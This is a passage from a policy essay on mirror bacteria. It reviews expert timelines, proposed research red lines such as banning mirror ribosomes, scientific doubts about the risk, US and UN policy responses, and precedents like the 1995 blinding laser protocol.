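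Most later estimates are close to the earlier one. In February 2026, WHO also said at least a decade, in almost the same words as the *Science* article. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, describes this as the general expectation. *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that studies emerging science, reports that most experts think mirror organisms will become feasible in one to three decades. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), which RAND published in November, gives 10 to 30 years.

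The later documents probably draw on the same few experts, so they are weaker confirmation than they seem. The lower limit has also stayed at about ten years for nearly two years, perhaps because the work has slowed since the warning or because ten years is a round number that nobody has recalculated. None of these summaries gives separate dates for the synthetic cell, the mirror ribosome and the final assembly, so readers can't tell which delay the experts expect to matter most. The dates are also based on a certain pace of laboratory work, which AI could change.

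### Five places to stop

Adamala and colleagues were clear that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but less clear about which earlier steps should be off limits. Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*. Two of the five coauthors, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, had also signed the *Science* article. The five worried that some people would read that article as allowing everything short of the last step, and others as forbidding any research that might someday help someone make mirror bacteria. As they point out, all of biochemistry produces knowledge that someone could use to make a mirror cell.

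One approach is to treat research as a slippery slope and look for places to put barriers. A barrier works only if people can tell which side of it they are on and the difference between the sides matters. Limiting gene editing to "serious disease" fails because people disagree about what is serious. The line between editing a patient's own cells and making changes that children inherit is much clearer.

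The table sets out their five candidates. Evans and colleagues discuss some of the entries directly, and the others follow from their descriptions.

| What nobody would be allowed to do | Would crossing the line be obvious? | Benefit lost | Distance left to a dangerous organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Fairly | Knowledge of how cells make proteins, and better protein drugs | The most |
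| Build a mirror ribosome | Yes | A possible way to make mirror drugs more efficiently | Considerable, but disputed |
| Enclose mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall | Yes | Mostly research on mirror cells themselves | Little |
| Make a mirror cell that can reproduce in the laboratory | Yes | Mirror cells as living drug factories | Very little |
| Make a mirror cell that can reproduce outside it | Perhaps only after an escape | Almost none | Almost none |

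A ban on building ordinary ribosomes would stop research furthest from mirror bacteria, but it would also block a lot of useful biology that has nothing to do with mirror life. Bans on the last steps before mirror bacteria would block little useful research but also provide little protection. Evans and colleagues doubt that anyone would do the work needed to make a mirror cell that can't reproduce if they could never take the next step. Stopping at a mirror cell that can live only in special laboratory conditions would be worse. Adamala and colleagues warn that evolution or human error could defeat such safeguards, and that other people could deliberately make a version without them.

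The Chinese scientist He Jiankui crossed the barrier against inherited gene editing in 2018, when babies were born from embryos he had edited, so Evans and colleagues are a little generous in saying it has held for 50 years. A court sent He Jiankui to prison and other scientists did not follow him, so the rule survived one violation. With mirror bacteria, one violation might be enough to cause the catastrophe that a rule was meant to prevent.

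### Why the mirror ribosome stands out

Evans and colleagues suggest that making a mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now, and WHO reports that some scientists consider it a red line. A living cell has to make its own proteins, so every route to a self-sustaining mirror cell needs a mirror ribosome, whether or not it passes through an ordinary synthetic cell first. Chemists can also make many useful mirror molecules without one, so a prohibition would still allow that work.

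How much the ban would hold back medicine is less certain. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly and tends not to react to them. According to the British roundtable, chemists can't yet make some of the most promising ones in large quantities. A mirror ribosome might help them do so. WHO thinks better chemistry could meet the medical need instead. If so, the ban would do little harm, but some patients may go without a drug if chemistry stays expensive.

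Scientists also disagree about how far short of mirror bacteria the ban would stop research. At the American workshop in September 2025, the biochemist Andrew Ellington said a mirror ribosome might be a red line because it could lead to a system that copies itself. Joel Schneider, another participant, thought significant hurdles might remain and asked what the next experiment would be. If Ellington is right, most of the protection comes from the difficulty of making the ribosome. A ban on only the finished ribosome would then let people make every part and stop just before completing it, so the ban would also have to cover a large part of a ribosome. That would make the limit less clear than Evans and colleagues suggest.

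Adamala and colleagues proposed different limits. They would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell, and would consider monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA. The British roundtable suggested limiting the length of mirror DNA. Length is easy to measure, but any limit is somewhat arbitrary, and long mirror DNA might be useful for storing data.

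In a reply to Evans and colleagues, a RAND scientist objected that barriers designed for pausing and reconsidering work only if people follow rules. Someone who wanted to kill everyone could not do the expensive basic research alone, but could complete the work if legitimate laboratories had done most of it. The scientist therefore calls for a "firebreak", a gap too wide for any such person to cross, even if this means losing some benefits. This argument is persuasive for an organism that could spread without limit. It also means that the right place to stop depends on what the most dangerous people could do by themselves, which will change as equipment gets cheaper. The UN board similarly says that falling costs would increase the number of people able to try.

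### Doubts about the danger

In 2025 Ting Zhu, a biochemist whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, defended that research. Zhu thinks a ban on creating anything dangerous, mirror or not, should be uncontroversial, but warns against trying to protect humanity from distant risks when so much is unknown. This view is fairly close to that of the *Science* article, in which Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on most work with mirror molecules. They and Zhu disagree mainly about the steps between mirror molecules and mirror bacteria, such as making a mirror ribosome.

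*Mirror Life*, a sceptical post on the science-blog archive Rogue Scholar, goes further. It argues that earlier biological scares led to calls for bans, that the benefits arrived without the disasters, and that governments should watch mirror research closely instead of banning it. Past false alarms are a fair reason to be cautious about new warnings. But the lack of a past catastrophe is weak reassurance about any existential risk, and earlier precautions may have prevented some of the predicted disasters.

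Other doubts concern the biology. AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, reported that a scientist named Perrin complained that the warning included too little about how the immune system might respond and about the "vast pharmacological arsenal" available. The arsenal may be limited, since WHO says that only a few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria. The point about immunity is harder to dismiss, because other scientists have proposed that immune systems might recognise the mirror sugars on such a cell, and at least one study suggests that some antibodies bind preferentially to right-handed amino acids. Nobody has tested whether the body could make enough of these antibodies to stop an infection.

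Participants at the American workshop said that significant evidence about the threat was missing and that views on it varied. Some thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from creating a self-copying mirror organism. One speaker thought it was too early to identify ways of reducing the risk. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which grew out of the *Science* article, had requested the workshop, so these doubts did not come only from hostile critics.

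Doubts about whether mirror bacteria are feasible or dangerous are weak arguments for making one, but both are reasons to keep restrictions on earlier steps narrow. If nobody can ever make a mirror bacterium, a ban on making one would sacrifice nothing, although a ban on earlier steps could still block useful research. If mirror bacteria are possible but harmless, the ban would sacrifice whatever good they would have done, which Adamala and colleagues, WHO and the Carnegie Endowment all expect to be small.

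At the workshop, the virologist Michael Imperiale offered questions for judging risky experiments, such as whether the work would clearly benefit humanity and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Gerald Epstein of RAND replied that weighing risks and benefits this way is inadequate if the risk is the end of multicellular life. Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify a risk that was clearly catastrophic and life-ending. This does not settle what to do when the risk is only possibly that severe, as it is with mirror bacteria.

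Researchers could settle parts of the dispute safely, for example by exposing immune cells to harmless mirror molecules. But the British roundtable concluded that many risks will remain unclear unless someone creates mirror life. Adamala and colleagues would lift their ban only if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, and such evidence may be impossible to produce without the organism. The legal scholar Alta Charo told the American workshop that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is really a prohibition. A prohibition may be the right policy for mirror bacteria, but its supporters should say plainly that they are proposing one.

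### What governments and funders have decided

A committee of UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, went furthest by recommending a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. Charo noted that UNESCO has no way to enforce one. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UKRI, Britain's public research funder, only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert who attended the British roundtable, was disappointed that there was no immediate moratorium.

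The firmest decision so far is a United States Government (2026) policy dated 20 July. It bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, including, according to a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy names the endpoint but none of the steps before it. Research that might lead to a prohibited result needs an independent review, so a mirror ribosome project might need one. However, the policy excludes results that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, and reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether that exclusion covers a mirror ribosome. The funding ban also doesn't apply to privately funded research, which the government left to later action. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reported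 in September that no government had yet banned such research by law.

The missing detail may come from a group that the Carnegie Endowment has convened, with leaders from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* says the group will recommend where to put guardrails and how governments can act. The fund that grew out of the *Science* article provides the group's staff support, so the group will have expert help, but its report shouldn't count as a fully independent assessment of the danger.

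### A forecast that changes its own outcome

The warning about mirror bacteria has already changed efforts to create them. Adamala gave up that goal and began to argue against it. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who used to pursue the goal, now agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. Over seven or eight years, the US government went from supporting first steps towards mirror cells to refusing to fund them.

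This makes the published dates harder to interpret. "Ten to 30 years" presumably assumes that people try. If no mirror bacterium exists in 2056, the forecast may have been wrong, or people may have heeded it and decided not to make one. The only way to tell would be to look at the steps that people were still free to take. If biologists had built ordinary synthetic cells by then and chemists could make most mirror parts, the forecast would look sound, and restraint would probably be the reason no one had made a mirror bacterium.

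The researchers warned about mirror bacteria publicly, whereas Szilard had tried to keep fission research secret. A public warning could give a malicious person the idea of making the bacteria. But scientists had already published their goal of creating mirror cells, and researchers in many countries could hardly agree to abandon that goal without discussing it openly.

Restraint was also easier here than with nuclear weapons. Carnegie points out that nuclear weapons gave a country a strategic advantage, and that some people once expected nuclear explosives to be useful for digging. Mirror bacteria seem to offer little strategic or practical benefit. An army that released them would endanger its own country, and chemists may be able to make the mirror drugs without them. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture covers only important basic capabilities. A world that never makes mirror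 bacteria would therefore fit the conjecture, because people could still make mirror drugs another way.

### A precedent for banning a weapon in advance

The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons is the nearest precedent, but blinding lasers were much closer to use than mirror bacteria are. At least one manufacturer already offered a portable one for sale, and nobody doubted that a laser could blind a person.

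The protocol bans weapons designed to cause permanent blindness but allows armies to use lasers for aiming and measuring distance, even if these sometimes blind people by accident. In Evans and colleagues' terms, this barrier is at the very bottom of the slope, since any army with modern lasers could quickly build a blinding weapon. The rule has lasted anyway, probably because armies have little need for such weapons and can win battles in other ways.

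The lack of demand is encouraging for mirror bacteria, but the laser protocol's choice of barrier is not a good model for them. If one country broke that protocol, the harm would be limited to the people it blinded, and other countries could respond. A ban that leaves only a short distance to the endpoint is tolerable when each violation does limited harm. For an organism that might spread around the world, a ban needs to cover some earlier step as well as the endpoint.

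### Building protection first

Bostrom's principle of differential technology development is to advance protective technologies before dangerous ones, and to slow the dangerous ones where possible. It aims to change the order in which technologies arrive, so it can help even if they all arrive eventually.

Better chemical methods for making mirror drugs may be the most useful protection against mirror bacteria, because they would remove the main practical reason to want a mirror organism. According to the British roundtable, current systems for spotting biological threats would miss mirror life because they recognise only natural molecules. Researchers could use harmless mirror molecules to develop better detectors, which might also help governments check whether anyone was breaking a ban.

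Treatments would help less. A few existing antibiotics would probably work, and researchers could develop more, but nobody could treat every wild animal, crop and patch of soil. Adamala and colleagues expect treatments to protect only some people and places, whereas with most diseases, enough preparation can keep an outbreak from becoming a catastrophe.

Some of the defences would also make mirror bacteria easier to create. For example, one proposed defence, mirror versions of the viruses that infect bacteria, would probably require much of the same mirror biology as a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues would therefore allow defensive research only if it achieved none of the key steps towards a mirror bacterium, which probably means going without some of the defences.
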